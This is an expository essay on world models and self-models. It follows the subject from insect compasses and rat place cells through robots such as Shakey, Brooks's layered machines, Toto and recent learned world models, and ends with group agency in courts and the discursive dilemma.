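Mussells Pires and colleagues also manipulated the goal signal. They used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two sites, about half the width of the structure apart, and switched repeatedly between them. At that spacing, each switch should have made the flies reverse direction, and they settled on headings 166° apart on average. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein showed no reversal. The headings differed from fly to fly, as expected if each fly's compass matches positions in the brain to directions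 in its own way. The researchers could therefore make a fly walk in a chosen direction by changing its goal signal while the scene around it behaved as before, although the method worked less well on flies that had been standing still.

Another experiment separated steering by compass from simply turning into the wind. The researchers blew air at a fly from a constant direction for 30 seconds, and it turned into the wind. When the air stopped, they shifted the bar by 180°, and normal flies turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced EPG cells also faced into the wind while it blew, but did not hold that direction afterwards.

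Disabling roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells had a much milder effect. Out of six wind directions, these flies held about 0.5 to 1.3 fewer than control flies. This small loss agrees with the model, in which the remaining cells can still produce a usable turn for most goals.

Flies with an intact compass often don't steer by it. In one set of recordings, Westeinde and colleagues counted only 157 of 701 shifts of 90° as corrected. They suggest that the brain can adjust how strongly the compass affects steering, perhaps according to how much the goal matters at the time. The 2025 study *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* found that a neuron carrying commands from the brain towards the legs combines steering signals from the compass circuit with others from smell and temperature.

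### Is a compass with a goal a map?

The fly does well on three of the four questions. Its compass combines sight with the fly's own turning movements, PFL3 cells compute turns from the result, and behaviour changes when only the internal signals change. The fly falls short on position, because the circuit has separate representations of the direction the fly faces and the direction it is to go, but no representation of place.

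This is best called a map of directions only. It is still more than a gauge, because the ring relates every direction to every other, so the fly can work out a turn for a new goal from any heading. But to steer for a place from anywhere, an animal also has to know where it is. A hospital visitor who has only a compass and knows only that the pharmacy lies to the north would reach it from the south entrance but miss it from the west entrance.

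### Ants, bees and being carried

Desert ants appear to meet that requirement with the running tally they keep by dead reckoning. In the classic test, an experimenter picks up an ant as it leaves a feeder and releases it somewhere else. If the feeder is 100 metres north of the nest and the release point is 50 metres east of the feeder, the ant walks about 100 metres south, ends up 50 metres east of the nest and starts to search. In unfamiliar terrain, the tally controls the ant's path and nothing corrects the error.

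In *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (2011), Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner argued that insects navigate using memories that they never combine. They built an artificial neural network that tracks a simulated insect's position by dead reckoning. It also stores vectors to feeding sites and a bank of separate landmark memories, each of which can provide a direction. A motivation system selects which memory is active. Only the dead-reckoning part of the network can use the information about absolute position. The simulated insect still takes some shortcuts that people had thought required a map.

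For example, an ant might know one feeder 100 metres north of its nest and another 100 metres east. At the first feeder, its tally is "100 metres north". If the memory of the second feeder becomes active, the ant moves until its tally matches "100 metres east", which takes it 141 metres south-east along a line it has never walked. Comparing the two vectors briefly gives the ant a small piece of a map, but this fails if someone carries the ant, because its tally no longer matches its position.

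In experiments published in 2005, Randolf Menzel and colleagues therefore caught honeybees at a feeder or hive, released them at unexpected places several hundred metres away, and tracked each one with radar. Bees that had learned a fixed route first flew the course that would have been right from where they were caught, as the ants did. They then searched in loops, and after that many flew straight home. Some flew to the feeder first and then to the hive. Menzel and colleagues concluded that bees have a map-like memory.

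The straight flights home are weak evidence of a map, because a bee that has explored the area could have linked many landmarks to the direction of the hive. The flights by way of the feeder are stronger evidence. A bee at an unexpected place that can head for either goal needs a second set of links, from landmarks to the direction of the feeder, or a way to work out that direction from its own position and the feeder's. It could work out the direction if a landmark corrected its dead-reckoning estimate of its position, but Cruse and Wehner's network doesn't allow landmark memory and dead reckoning to share information.

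James Cheeseman led a later experiment by Menzel's group that tried to rule out dependence on the sun. In 2014 the group reported that bees with a shifted internal clock first flew in the wrong direction but then got home about as well as other bees. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that views of the surrounding terrain could explain the result. Neither side had an experiment like those on fruit flies, in which a researcher would change a bee's supposed position on its map and see whether it flew the corresponding course.

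### Tolman's rats

Before this dispute, the American psychologist Edward Tolman had proposed that rats might steer by an internal map. He was arguing against colleagues who thought that rewards simply strengthen the responses that come before them.

In a 1930 study by Tolman and Charles Honzik, some rats found food at the end of a maze every day, and others found none for the first ten days. The second group made many errors during that time. On the eleventh day they found food, and by the next day they made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed all along. They had evidently learned the maze without reward and used what they knew once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

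In another maze, three paths of different lengths led from the start towards the food. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short path before this stretch, rats backed out and took the medium path. When they blocked the shared stretch instead, most rats took the long path at once, without trying the medium one. The rats' response function had changed in a single trial, without the slow retraining that a habit needs.

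These results show that a rat can use knowledge about one part of a maze to change what it does in another. They do not show that the rat knows distances or directions, because a rat that remembered only which stretch leads to which could pass both tests. That memory would still be a world model, in the form of a map of connections much like a subway map.

### Place cells and paths ahead

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later proposed that these neurons, called place cells, form the basis of Tolman's map. Together the cells cover all of a familiar space, and the ones active at any moment indicate the rat's location.

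A map is more useful for planning if its user can consider places other than its current location. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for this ability in rats in an open arena. The rats alternated between searching for food at unpredictable places and returning to a "home" location, which changed each day. Most journeys home therefore began somewhere new. The equipment could record about 250 place cells at once, enough to work out which places the cells represented in each fiftieth of a second.

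Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its position to the goal, usually one it had not taken before. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) linked a different kind of sequence, which occurs while rats are moving, to where they are going. It is as though the red dot left the rat's position, ran along a possible route and came back. This would fit the stage of Ismael's loop at which a system compares courses of action before it issues a command.

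*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the brain keeps the goal separate from the layout. Rats ran along a straight track with ten water wells. Two goals stayed at the ends, and a middle one moved partway through the session. A program that estimated the rat's position from the activity of its neurons was off by about 12.6 cm when trained on all the goal arrangements together and by 12.7 cm when trained on each separately, so the cells' firing locations had changed little overall. But many cells fired more or less strongly when the goal moved, and this difference formed a pattern nearly independent of the one for position.

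Golipour and colleagues also silenced the nucleus reuniens, a relay between the front of the brain and the hippocampus. This weakened both the goal pattern and the bias of the advance sequences towards the goal, while the code for position remained intact. Ismael's account leads one to expect this kind of map, in which the goal can change without altering the layout. The experiment also identifies a source for the goal signal, but it doesn't show whether the sequences guide the rat or only accompany a choice that other parts of the brain have made.

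### Making a mouse act as if it were elsewhere

*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) describes something close to the intervention test on place cells. Mice with their heads held still ran through a two-metre virtual corridor. To earn sugar water, they had to wait three seconds in a reward zone near the end and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

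The researchers recorded about 600 neurons in each session and found the place cells active in the reward zone. They then used light to activate some of these cells when the mouse was halfway along the corridor, and about 15 responded on average. The mice licked more at the halfway point than before, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.01, from 12 sessions with 8 mice). The increase was larger when more reward-zone cells responded, and the number of responding cells accounted for about a third of the variation between sessions (*R*² = 0.34).

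Stimulation alone did not cause the licking. Activating a larger number of neurons that weren't place cells didn't produce it, and neither did activating place cells for the start of the corridor. After these start cells were activated halfway along the corridor, mice ran past the reward zone more often than in the reward-cell sessions, as though they had further to go.

Both errors make sense if the stimulation gave the mice a false position. But mice normally slow down in the reward zone, and their average speed at the halfway point did not change detectably. Over successive trials they also began to slow down before reaching that point, which suggests that they came to expect something there. Cells active in a reward zone might signal both the mouse's location and that a reward is due. The overshooting after start-cell stimulation is harder to explain that way, though it appeared only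 after the stimulation had ended. Robinson and colleagues have good evidence that stimulating a handful of place cells can influence behaviour. Their evidence that this moved the mouse's position on its map is suggestive but comes from few animals.

### Finding home with a silent hippocampus

Stimulation can show that a map is able to affect movement, but not that an animal normally needs the map. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues (2023) trained rats on Pfeiffer and Foster's task and then injected the hippocampus with a drug that stops neurons firing. In other, anaesthetised rats, the dose cut evoked firing by 99% in the upper part of the hippocampus and by 85% in the middle part.

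After an injection of the drug, the 28 rats took longer paths home only on the second to fourth trials of the day, when the home location was still new. From the fifth trial on, their paths were about as direct as after an injection without the drug. This effect is much smaller than we would expect if the advance sequences guide the journey home.

The drug was strong enough to disrupt some navigation. Fifteen of the same rats also learned to swim to a hidden platform that moved every day. Without the drug, they found the platform much faster after the first trial, but with it they showed almost no improvement over the day's four trials.

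Duszkiewicz and colleagues attribute the difference to dead reckoning. Suppose a rat leaves home, wanders and finds food 60 cm east and 80 cm north of home. From a running tally of its movements, it knows that home is 100 cm away, roughly to the south-west, and it can run straight there by a path it has never taken. In the pool, the experimenters lift the rat out after each trial and put it back at a new point. This makes the tally useless, as with the carried ant, so the rat has to find its position from landmarks.

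On this account, the hippocampal sequences in the arena might reflect a route that another part of the brain has worked out. Ismael's example of a central map whose prescriptions have no effect on the body would then have a real counterpart, at least in this task. However, the argument relies partly on elimination. The researchers did not locate the dead-reckoning system, and silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference either. They also mention that the rats may instead have gradually learned that one area of the arena was worth more than the rest.

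According to *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, a 2012 conference report, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues suppressed hippocampal activity in rats during the brief bursts in which many of these sequences occur. This made the rats worse at learning a task that required them to keep track of recent events, but not at using a rule that stayed the same. So the sequences probably matter when the right choice depends on what has just happened.

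### Between the map and the muscles

Place cells do not connect directly to muscles. For a rat to act on its map, other regions have to combine its position with a goal, select a direction and convert it into steps. In the fly, researchers can follow this conversion from the compass through the PFL3 cells to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Less is known about the corresponding path in mammals. Mussells Pires and colleagues point to cells in the bat's hippocampus that fire when a landing perch lies at a particular angle from the bat's heading, much as the summed activity of PFL3 cells on one side depends on the angle to the fly's goal. They think that mammals may make a similar comparison between heading and goal. If so, the mammal's map of places would also be used to choose between turning left and right.

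Animals can also learn to move accurately without a working map. Howard Eichenbaum and colleagues reported in 1990 that rats with damaged connections to the hippocampus could learn to swim to a hidden platform if they always started from the same point. When the rats had to start from somewhere new, many got lost. They had learned one route but lacked the map of the layout they needed to work out another.

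Healthy rats come to rely on routes too. In a 1996 experiment, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to enter a cross-shaped maze from the south and turn left into the west arm for food. They then tested the rats from the north, where a left turn led into the east arm instead. After about a week of training, most rats turned right, towards where the food had been. After another week, most turned left, repeating the turn they had practised.

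Packard and McGaugh also injected an anaesthetic into one of two brain regions before the tests. In the first test, numbing the hippocampus removed the rats' preference for the correct place. In the second, numbing the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, made rats go to the correct place again. They still knew where the food was, but with practice that knowledge had stopped controlling which way they turned.

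## Robots with and without maps

Roboticists know whether a machine has a map because they decide whether to give it one. In the late 1960s a team in California built Shakey, a robot that planned its routes using a central map. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that had no central map and moved much faster than Shakey. Ismael puts Brooks's robots in the same class as ant colonies.

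### Shakey's central model

The Stanford Research Institute worked on the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range-finder on top and wire "cat whiskers" that detected collisions. A large computer controlled it by radio.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the team's reports on the second, more capable version of the robot. This version's world model was a list of statements in formal logic, about 170 of them at the start of one experiment, which every routine in the system could access. The statements gave the positions of walls, doors and boxes in feet on a single grid. The list also included Shakey's own position and heading, so Shakey had a self-model in Ismael's sense.

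The model also held an estimate of how far off the robot's recorded position might be, and this estimate grew with every movement. When the estimate passed a set limit, Shakey took a picture of a nearby landmark, such as a doorjamb, worked out its own position from the picture and corrected the record.

A program called STRIPS planned Shakey's actions. It described each action by what must be true beforehand, what stops being true and what becomes true. For example, to go through a door, Shakey has to be next to it and the door has to be clear. Afterwards, Shakey is in the next room and no longer in the old one. STRIPS searched for a chain of actions that would make the goal true.

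In one experiment, Shakey had to push a box in front of a doorway two rooms away. The researchers put an unexpected box in its path, blocking the door it was about to use. Shakey located the box with its camera, added it to the model and marked the door as blocked. It then reached the same room through a different door. It could keep using its stored plan because the plan had blanks for the names of rooms and doors, which a supervising program could fill in differently.

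The intervention test takes one line of typing on Shakey, because the researchers had a command for replacing any entry in its model, including its position. Suppose Shakey is at (5, 5), facing along the *y*-axis, and has to reach (5, 15). It should roll straight ahead for 10 feet. If someone changes its recorded position to (15, 5), it will turn 45° to the left and roll about 14 feet, the correct route from the false position. It will end up 10 feet to the left of its target, unless a whisker touches a wall first.

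The robot Shakey had reflexes that bypassed its planner. It would not move while a whisker was touching something, and it stopped whenever its push-bar lost contact with the box it was pushing. The planner could switch off either reflex.

### Why Shakey was slow

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) timed STRIPS on five problems in a seven-room environment. They ran it from scratch and then with access to plans it had stored from the earlier problems.

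| Problem | Planning from scratch | Planning with stored plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 steps, 3 min 5 s | 4 steps, 3 min 5 s |
| 2 | 6 steps, 9 min 42 s | 6 steps, 3 min 54 s |
| 3 | 5 steps, 7 min 3 s | 5 steps, 6 min 34 s |
| 4 | 7 steps, 14 min 9 s | 6 steps, 4 min 37 s |
| 5 | No solution | 11 steps, 9 min 13 s |

These times don't include movement. When it is included, forming and carrying out a plan took hours even on a very good day, according to Moravec (1998) in *Shakey the robot*. In the retrospective *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) suggest that the robot probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

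The computers of the time caused some of the delay. Kuipers and colleagues report that by November 2014, three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had together travelled 1,000 km through its buildings without a driver. Those robots also kept track of their position on a map, so having a map doesn't make a robot slow.

Searching for a plan also takes time, and faster hardware only delays the point at which the search becomes too slow. Starting from scratch, STRIPS examined 10 possible situations to find the four-step plan and 51 to find the seven-step plan. One remedy, shown in the table, is to reuse old plans. The practised rats did something somewhat similar when they stopped consulting their map, but Shakey still checked each step of a stored plan against its model.

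Keeping the model accurate was also difficult. When Shakey moved, its coordinates changed, and a statement that it was next to a certain box could become false. The team made each action update only the basic facts. Every other statement was stored with a list of the basic facts it depended on, and the system deleted the statement if any of those facts had been removed.

The team also made the surroundings easier for the camera to interpret by painting the blocks red, grey or white, keeping the lighting even and choosing floor tiles with no visible markings. Brooks took this as a sign that central models worked only in rooms that people had simplified for them.

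### Brooks's layered robots

Shakey passed information from sensing to modelling to planning and only then to action. Brooks objected that such a robot can act no faster than the whole chain allows, and that a fault in any link stops it. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he divided the controller into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete activity by itself.

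His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the second made it wander in a new direction every ten seconds or so, and the third made it head for distant places. In the lowest layer, each sonar reading acted as a push away from the detected object, and the push weakened with the square of the distance.

Suppose a wall is 1 metre ahead of the robot and a chair is 2 metres to its left. The wall pushes the robot straight back with a strength of 1, and the chair pushes it to the right with a strength of 1/4, so the robot retreats 14° to the right of straight back. If the wandering layer now adds a push to the left with a strength of 1, the total is 1 back and 3/4 to the left, and the robot retreats 37° to the left of straight back. Neither layer has recorded where the wall or the chair is, and a moment later both act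 on new readings.

A higher layer takes control by replacing or blocking a signal inside a lower one for a fixed time. The lower layer keeps running and takes over again as soon as the interference stops. An engineer can therefore get the first layer working and build the next one on top without changing it. If the top layer breaks down, the lower layers still steer the robot away from walls.

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) describes the layers as independent producers of activity that interact directly with the world and very little with one another. He concludes that in such a robot "everything is both central and peripheral". He also suspects that researchers planned robots around a central processor because their computers had one. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he argues that the state of computer architecture has strongly influenced models of thought.

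Brooks thought that the world could serve as its own model because a stored description goes out of date and needs checking, whereas a sensor reading is always current. Herbert, a later robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its arm started to move when the wheels had stopped turning, without receiving a message that the robot had reached a can. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers. As a result, Herbert would take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to accept things from people.

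### Fast robots and new goals

Ismael agrees that these robots are extremely fast in a wide range of environments. But she objects that they are not flexible "at the level of response function", and that nobody can program them to carry out long, complex plans without adding a self-representational loop.

Even without a map, Herbert could change its response function at once, with no retraining. When it had a can in its hand, it headed home instead of looking for another, so the same view of a doorway could lead to different movements. But like the vending machine, Herbert could only switch between responses that its designers had wired in. They would have had to rebuild part of the controller to send it to a particular office, whereas a visitor could type a new task for Shakey in English.

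Brooks answered a related criticism, that he allowed a robot no representations at all. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares its title with his own paper, quotes his later reply, in which he called the criticism invalid. He rejected the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he accepted "partial models of the world".

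He would therefore probably have told Ismael that a long series of actions doesn't need a long plan. Herbert finds a can, picks it up and takes it home because each step creates the conditions that trigger the next. An observer might credit it with a plan, just as people credit termites with one. This answer works well when the order of steps never changes, but not when someone gives the robot a destination its designers hadn't thought of, which is the case Ismael cares about most.

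### A map made of behaviours

Around 1990, Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto that could go to a chosen destination without a central model. Toto had a ring of sonar sensors and a compass. Its lower layers avoided obstacles and followed walls while another layer detected landmarks, which were long stretches of similar readings, such as those from a wall on the left or a corridor running north.

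Whenever Toto detected a new landmark, it assigned the landmark a behaviour, which was a small piece of the controller. Each behaviour stored its landmark's type, compass direction and rough length, and could exchange messages with the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. The map consisted entirely of these behaviours. They all compared their stored descriptions with the current sensor readings at the same time, and the one that matched became active. The active behaviour signalled its neighbour in the direction of travel that the robot was approaching, which helped Toto tell two similar corridors apart.

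A person could send Toto back to any landmark it had visited. The behaviour for that landmark sent out a message, and each behaviour that received it added the length of its own landmark and passed it on. Suppose Toto is in corridor A and can reach the goal, C, through either B, which is 3 metres long, or D, which is 8 metres long. The behaviour for A receives a total of 3 through B and 8 through D, so Toto sets off towards B. If the goal is D instead, D's message arrives directly and Toto sets off the other way, even though its sensor readings are the same. If Toto finds the way to B blocked and drops that link, the only message from C arrives through D.

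Like the value field in the model of foraging ants, the messages spread over the map and mark every landmark with its distance from the goal. Unlike the hospital with painted arrows, Toto stores the layout separately from the directions, so it works out new directions whenever it receives a goal.

Toto's position is separate from both. If an engineer switched activity from A's behaviour to C's without moving the robot, Toto would take the direction that is right from C, whatever goal she then chose. An engineer's search for a hidden map on the ship had to meet the same condition, so the behaviours are a map, even though they are not all stored in one place.

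A distributed map, like a ship's chart split between several computers, is a centre only if something combines its contents. In Toto, the active behaviour does this by comparing the totals it receives from its neighbours. Toto therefore has a centre, but it moves between parts of the controller as the robot travels. Ismael, who allows distributed maps, can accept this. It is a problem for the claim that everything in such a robot is equally central, because while Toto is in A, the behaviour for A chooses the route and the behaviour for a distant corridor doesn't.

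Toto also makes Ismael's trade-off between speed and flexibility look less strict. It finds its place as quickly on a large map as on a small one, because all the landmarks check for a match at the same time. While the messages spread, the lower layers keep it moving safely. Toto gives up some flexibility for this speed. Its map records only which landmarks adjoin one another and roughly how long they are, so it cannot work out a short cut across an open hall, whereas Shakey could do so from its coordinates. The map also controls only the choice of route, and the lower layers steer Toto around obstacles such as chairs.

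### Robots that model their own bodies

Shakey tracked its position in the building but could not have detected that it had lost a wheel. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot with the opposite abilities. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and sensors for its joint angles and tilt. It had information about its parts but not about how they fitted together.

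The robot began with a random movement and recorded the result. A computer then produced 15 candidate models of the body, each a different arrangement of the parts that might explain the readings. Next, the computer looked for a movement whose outcome the models disagreed about most. For example, if one model has a leg at the side and another has it at the back, lifting that leg will tilt the body differently in each. The robot carried out the movement, and the computer discarded or revised the models whose predictions were wrong. After 16 physical movements, the computer used the best model to design a way of walking in simulation, which the robot then tried.

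The researchers later removed part of one leg. When the readings no longer fitted its model, the robot went back to testing candidates, found one with a shorter leg and worked out a new gait. The robot found the right arrangement more often when it chose movements to settle disagreements between candidates than when it chose them at random. With the same gait, the real robot usually travelled less far than its simulated model.

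Lipson's group has since replaced the list of parts with neural networks that learn from movement alone. In *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines* (2019), Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had an arm with four joints make about a thousand random movements. The arm then used the model learned from these movements to pick up objects and drop them in a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it relied on the model throughout. After the researchers swapped in a deformed part, the arm detected the mismatch and retrained the model.

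In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues in the group filmed a moving robot arm for about three hours with five cameras placed around it. A network learned to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point at given joint angles, with an error of about 1% of the arm's working space. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson needed only a short video from one ordinary camera.

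Roboticists call all of these self-models, but "body model" is a clearer name here because, unlike Ismael's self-models, they leave out the surroundings. A robot can use a body model to predict where its hand will go if its elbow bends, but the four-legged robot could not have used its model to find the door.

The two kinds of model have a similar structure. A body model has a fixed layout (the lengths of the limbs and how they join) and a movable marker (the current joint angles). The ship's fuel table and its clip worked in the same way, and Hauser's wider definition would probably cover both. Damage changes the layout, so a robot that loses half a leg has to revise its body model, while one that has walked across the room only has to update its position on its map.

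A body model can control behaviour just as a chart can. The intact four-legged robot would presumably limp if it used the model of its damaged body. But a robot can also recover from damage without diagnosing it. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a catalogue of about 13,000 gaits, computed beforehand by simulating its undamaged body. After being damaged, the robot tried a promising gait, lowered its performance estimates for similar ones if that failed, and usually found a working gait in under two minutes. The catalogue covered only walking. With a corrected body model, a robot could also work out how to do something new, such as push a box with its remaining legs.

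### World models and fast controllers

Many robots of 2025 and 2026 combine a large learned network with fast motor control. The large network may be a world model that predicts what the robot would see after an action. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second part to predict the effects of actions, using under 62 hours of robot-arm video and data on the arms' movements.

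The researchers gave an arm a picture of the result they wanted. The system tried out hundreds of possible movements inside the model, chose the one whose predicted result was most like the picture, carried it out and looked again. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks the researchers also supplied pictures of the stages in between, so the system, unlike STRIPS, did not have to find the order of steps.

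Choosing one movement took about 16 seconds. A planner based on a video generator took about four minutes, longer than STRIPS needed for its shortest plan. Both planners used a world model to choose only how far the hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should open. A conventional controller then calculated the joint forces needed to carry out each movement, updating them many times a second.

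The delay is shrinking. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), from the chip company Nvidia, describes DreamZero, a network with 14 billion parameters that predicts video and the robot's actions together about seven times a second. After each burst of movement, DreamZero replaces the frames it predicted with those the camera recorded.

A robot can have a fast and a slow part without steering by a world model. In *GR00T N1* (2025), also from Nvidia, the slow part interprets the camera picture and a spoken or written instruction about ten times a second, and the fast part generates movements 120 times a second. Neither part has to predict how the scene will change. The researchers used a video generator only beforehand, to expand 88 hours of recorded demonstrations into 827 hours of training material.

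*Robotic World Model* (2025), by Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter, goes further in this direction. A legged robot's controller is trained inside a learned world model and then runs on the real robot without it. The controller may have absorbed some of the world model's information, and the theorems about versatile agents suggest when it must have, but changing the original model after training would not affect how the robot walks.

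Self-location remains a weak point even where the world model chooses the actions. The V-JEPA 2 system receives the position of the robot's hand relative to the base of the arm, but not the position of the camera. It has to infer from the picture which way a command to go left will move the arm, and its errors grow as the camera moves round. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The system has no entry for the camera's position that anyone could read and correct, as Shakey had for its own position.

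## Companies, courts and markets: when an organisation is an agent

Unlike a robot's motors, the members of a court or a company have opinions about what it should do, and they can argue, vote and refuse. People still say that a court has ruled or that a company has decided to close a factory, and they sue companies and sign treaties with states. Ismael takes this way of talking literally for self-governing groups, but not for crowds.

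### Three kinds of unity

Ismael finds three kinds of unity in self-governing groups. The first is synthetic unity, which a group has when it puts reports from different sources into one frame, as detectives do with a timeline and Hutchins's navigation team did with a chart. The detectives' finished account may describe a sequence of events that no witness saw in full. It also shows them where a report is missing and where two reports conflict.

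The second is univocity, which a group has when it turns many opinions, some of them opposed, into one official view. In her 2006 paper, Ismael held that any group that did this had a collective voice. By 2014 she also required the group to put its view into words and attribute it to itself, as in "we, the jury, find the defendant guilty". A ship's chart has synthetic unity but doesn't meet the later standard for having a voice.

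The third is dynamical unity, which a group has when its parts act under the command of that voice. For example, voters approve a law in a referendum, and the law then restricts what each of them may do. Ismael also mentions a committee that agrees on a plan and disbands, leaving each member to carry out a part. This is a weak case by her own standards, because once the committee has disbanded, nobody gathers new information or revises the plan.

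A group can have one kind of unity without the others. A commission of inquiry may combine the evidence well and publish a unanimous report that every ministry ignores. Ismael points out that a country's government can govern very little.

### Why the voice belongs to the group

When the US Supreme Court decides a case, one person may read out the result, but the opinion is the court's. The decision comes from a procedure that involves all the justices, so no individual on the bench makes it. Ismael compares searching for such an individual to Dennett searching the brain for a self, and neither search will succeed.

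In English criminal courts, for example, a judge can sometimes accept a verdict on which ten of twelve jurors agree. Suppose the foreman is one of the two who voted to acquit. When he says "guilty", he is giving the jury's verdict, not his own, so he isn't lying or changing his mind. His words have authority only because they follow from the vote, so if he said "not guilty" by a slip of the tongue, the other jurors would object and the court would try to correct the record.

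Elections show how much the voice depends on the procedure. Suppose 100 people choose between three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Adams | Brown | Clark |
| 35 | Brown | Clark | Adams |
| 25 | Clark | Brown | Adams |

Suppose Adams gets the most first choices in an election against Brown and Clark. Adams wins if first choices decide the result. If the top two go to a second round instead, Clark's supporters switch to Brown, who beats Adams by 60 to 40, even though no voter has changed an opinion. Ismael accepts that "the will of the people" has no definite meaning until there is a rule for calculating it from individual opinions.

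She infers that announcing a collective decision differs from reporting a fact. A journalist who says the day before the verdict that the jury will convict may be right, but the jury has decided nothing until it delivers its verdict. Announcing the decision makes it true, provided the right person announces it in the right way.

A group that speaks in this way also takes on an obligation to be consistent. If the court holds in one case that a law is valid and in the next that the same law is invalid, critics can fault the court and expect it to explain or correct itself, although nobody can fault two justices for disagreeing with each other.

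It isn't always clear whom a group's "we" includes. When jurors say "we", they mean all twelve of them. But with a company such as BP, Ismael thinks it more natural to say that the agent is the company's official standpoint, since many employees don't share the company's attitudes or identify with them.

### Three judges and a contract

A group can fail to reach a consistent view even if all its members are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts, and Pettit (2003) extended it to groups in general in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calling it "the discursive dilemma". In one of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

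| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority views contradict one another. The defendant wins by two to one if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two earlier questions and draws the conclusion that follows. Pettit calls these the conclusion-centred and premise-centred procedures. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) observe in *The Many as One* that the court's choice of procedure determines who wins such cases.

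A better voting rule would not remove the problem. Suppose the court treats its judges equally and applies the same rule to every statement, so that only the number of votes matters, and that it must accept either a statement or its denial, but never both. If two judges say there was a contract and one says there was not, the court must accept either the statement with two votes or the one with a single vote.

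- If two votes are enough and one is not, the court accepts the contract and the breach but rejects liability.
- If one vote is enough and two are not, the court rejects the contract and the breach but accepts liability.

Each result is self-contradictory, so no rule of this kind works for these three judges. In 2002, Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved more generally that a group must give up one of the conditions if it wants consistent views on connected questions, whatever its members think. The premise-centred procedure drops the condition that every statement be treated alike, because the judges don't vote on liability.

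Pettit also describes a case in which a group's decision goes against the view of every member. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a chairman who takes a show of hands on each one will announce that the company has approved the sacrifice.

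### Keeping to earlier judgements

A group could try to avoid the dilemma by never voting on its reasons. Pettit replies that the problem will return over time. Suppose a political party that has ruled out borrowing votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to spend more on everything else, its earlier decisions commit it to saying no. But a majority may still say yes, even if each member has been consistent. One may want to cut defence to pay for everything else, another to cut everything else to pay for defence, and a third to raise taxes to pay for both.

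The party could insist on unanimity, but it would seldom decide anything. It could reverse one of its earlier votes, and sometimes it should, but if it did this every time, nobody could rely on its promises. If it kept all three policies, it would be ridiculed. Pettit concludes that any group with a lasting purpose is under heavy pressure to reason as a group, letting its past decisions limit its later ones.

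This reasoning is the basis for the claim that some groups have minds. Philosophers generally expect an agent to revise its beliefs when they conflict and to act on the ones it keeps. A group that adopts whatever most members think at the moment won't do this reliably, but one that reasons as a group will. In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that group agents really exist over and above their individual members. Pettit concedes that they are unusual agents. They have no senses of their own, they either believe something or don't, without degrees of confidence, and they have views only on matters related to their purpose.

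Ismael's requirement of a self-model overlaps with this one. To stay consistent, the party needs a record of what it has decided, and this record represents the party itself. The intervention test can be applied to the record. Suppose a clerk alters the June minutes to show that the party voted to cut defence spending. A party that reasons from its record will then conclude in September that it has money for schools, whereas a party that votes afresh each time will vote as it would have without the change.

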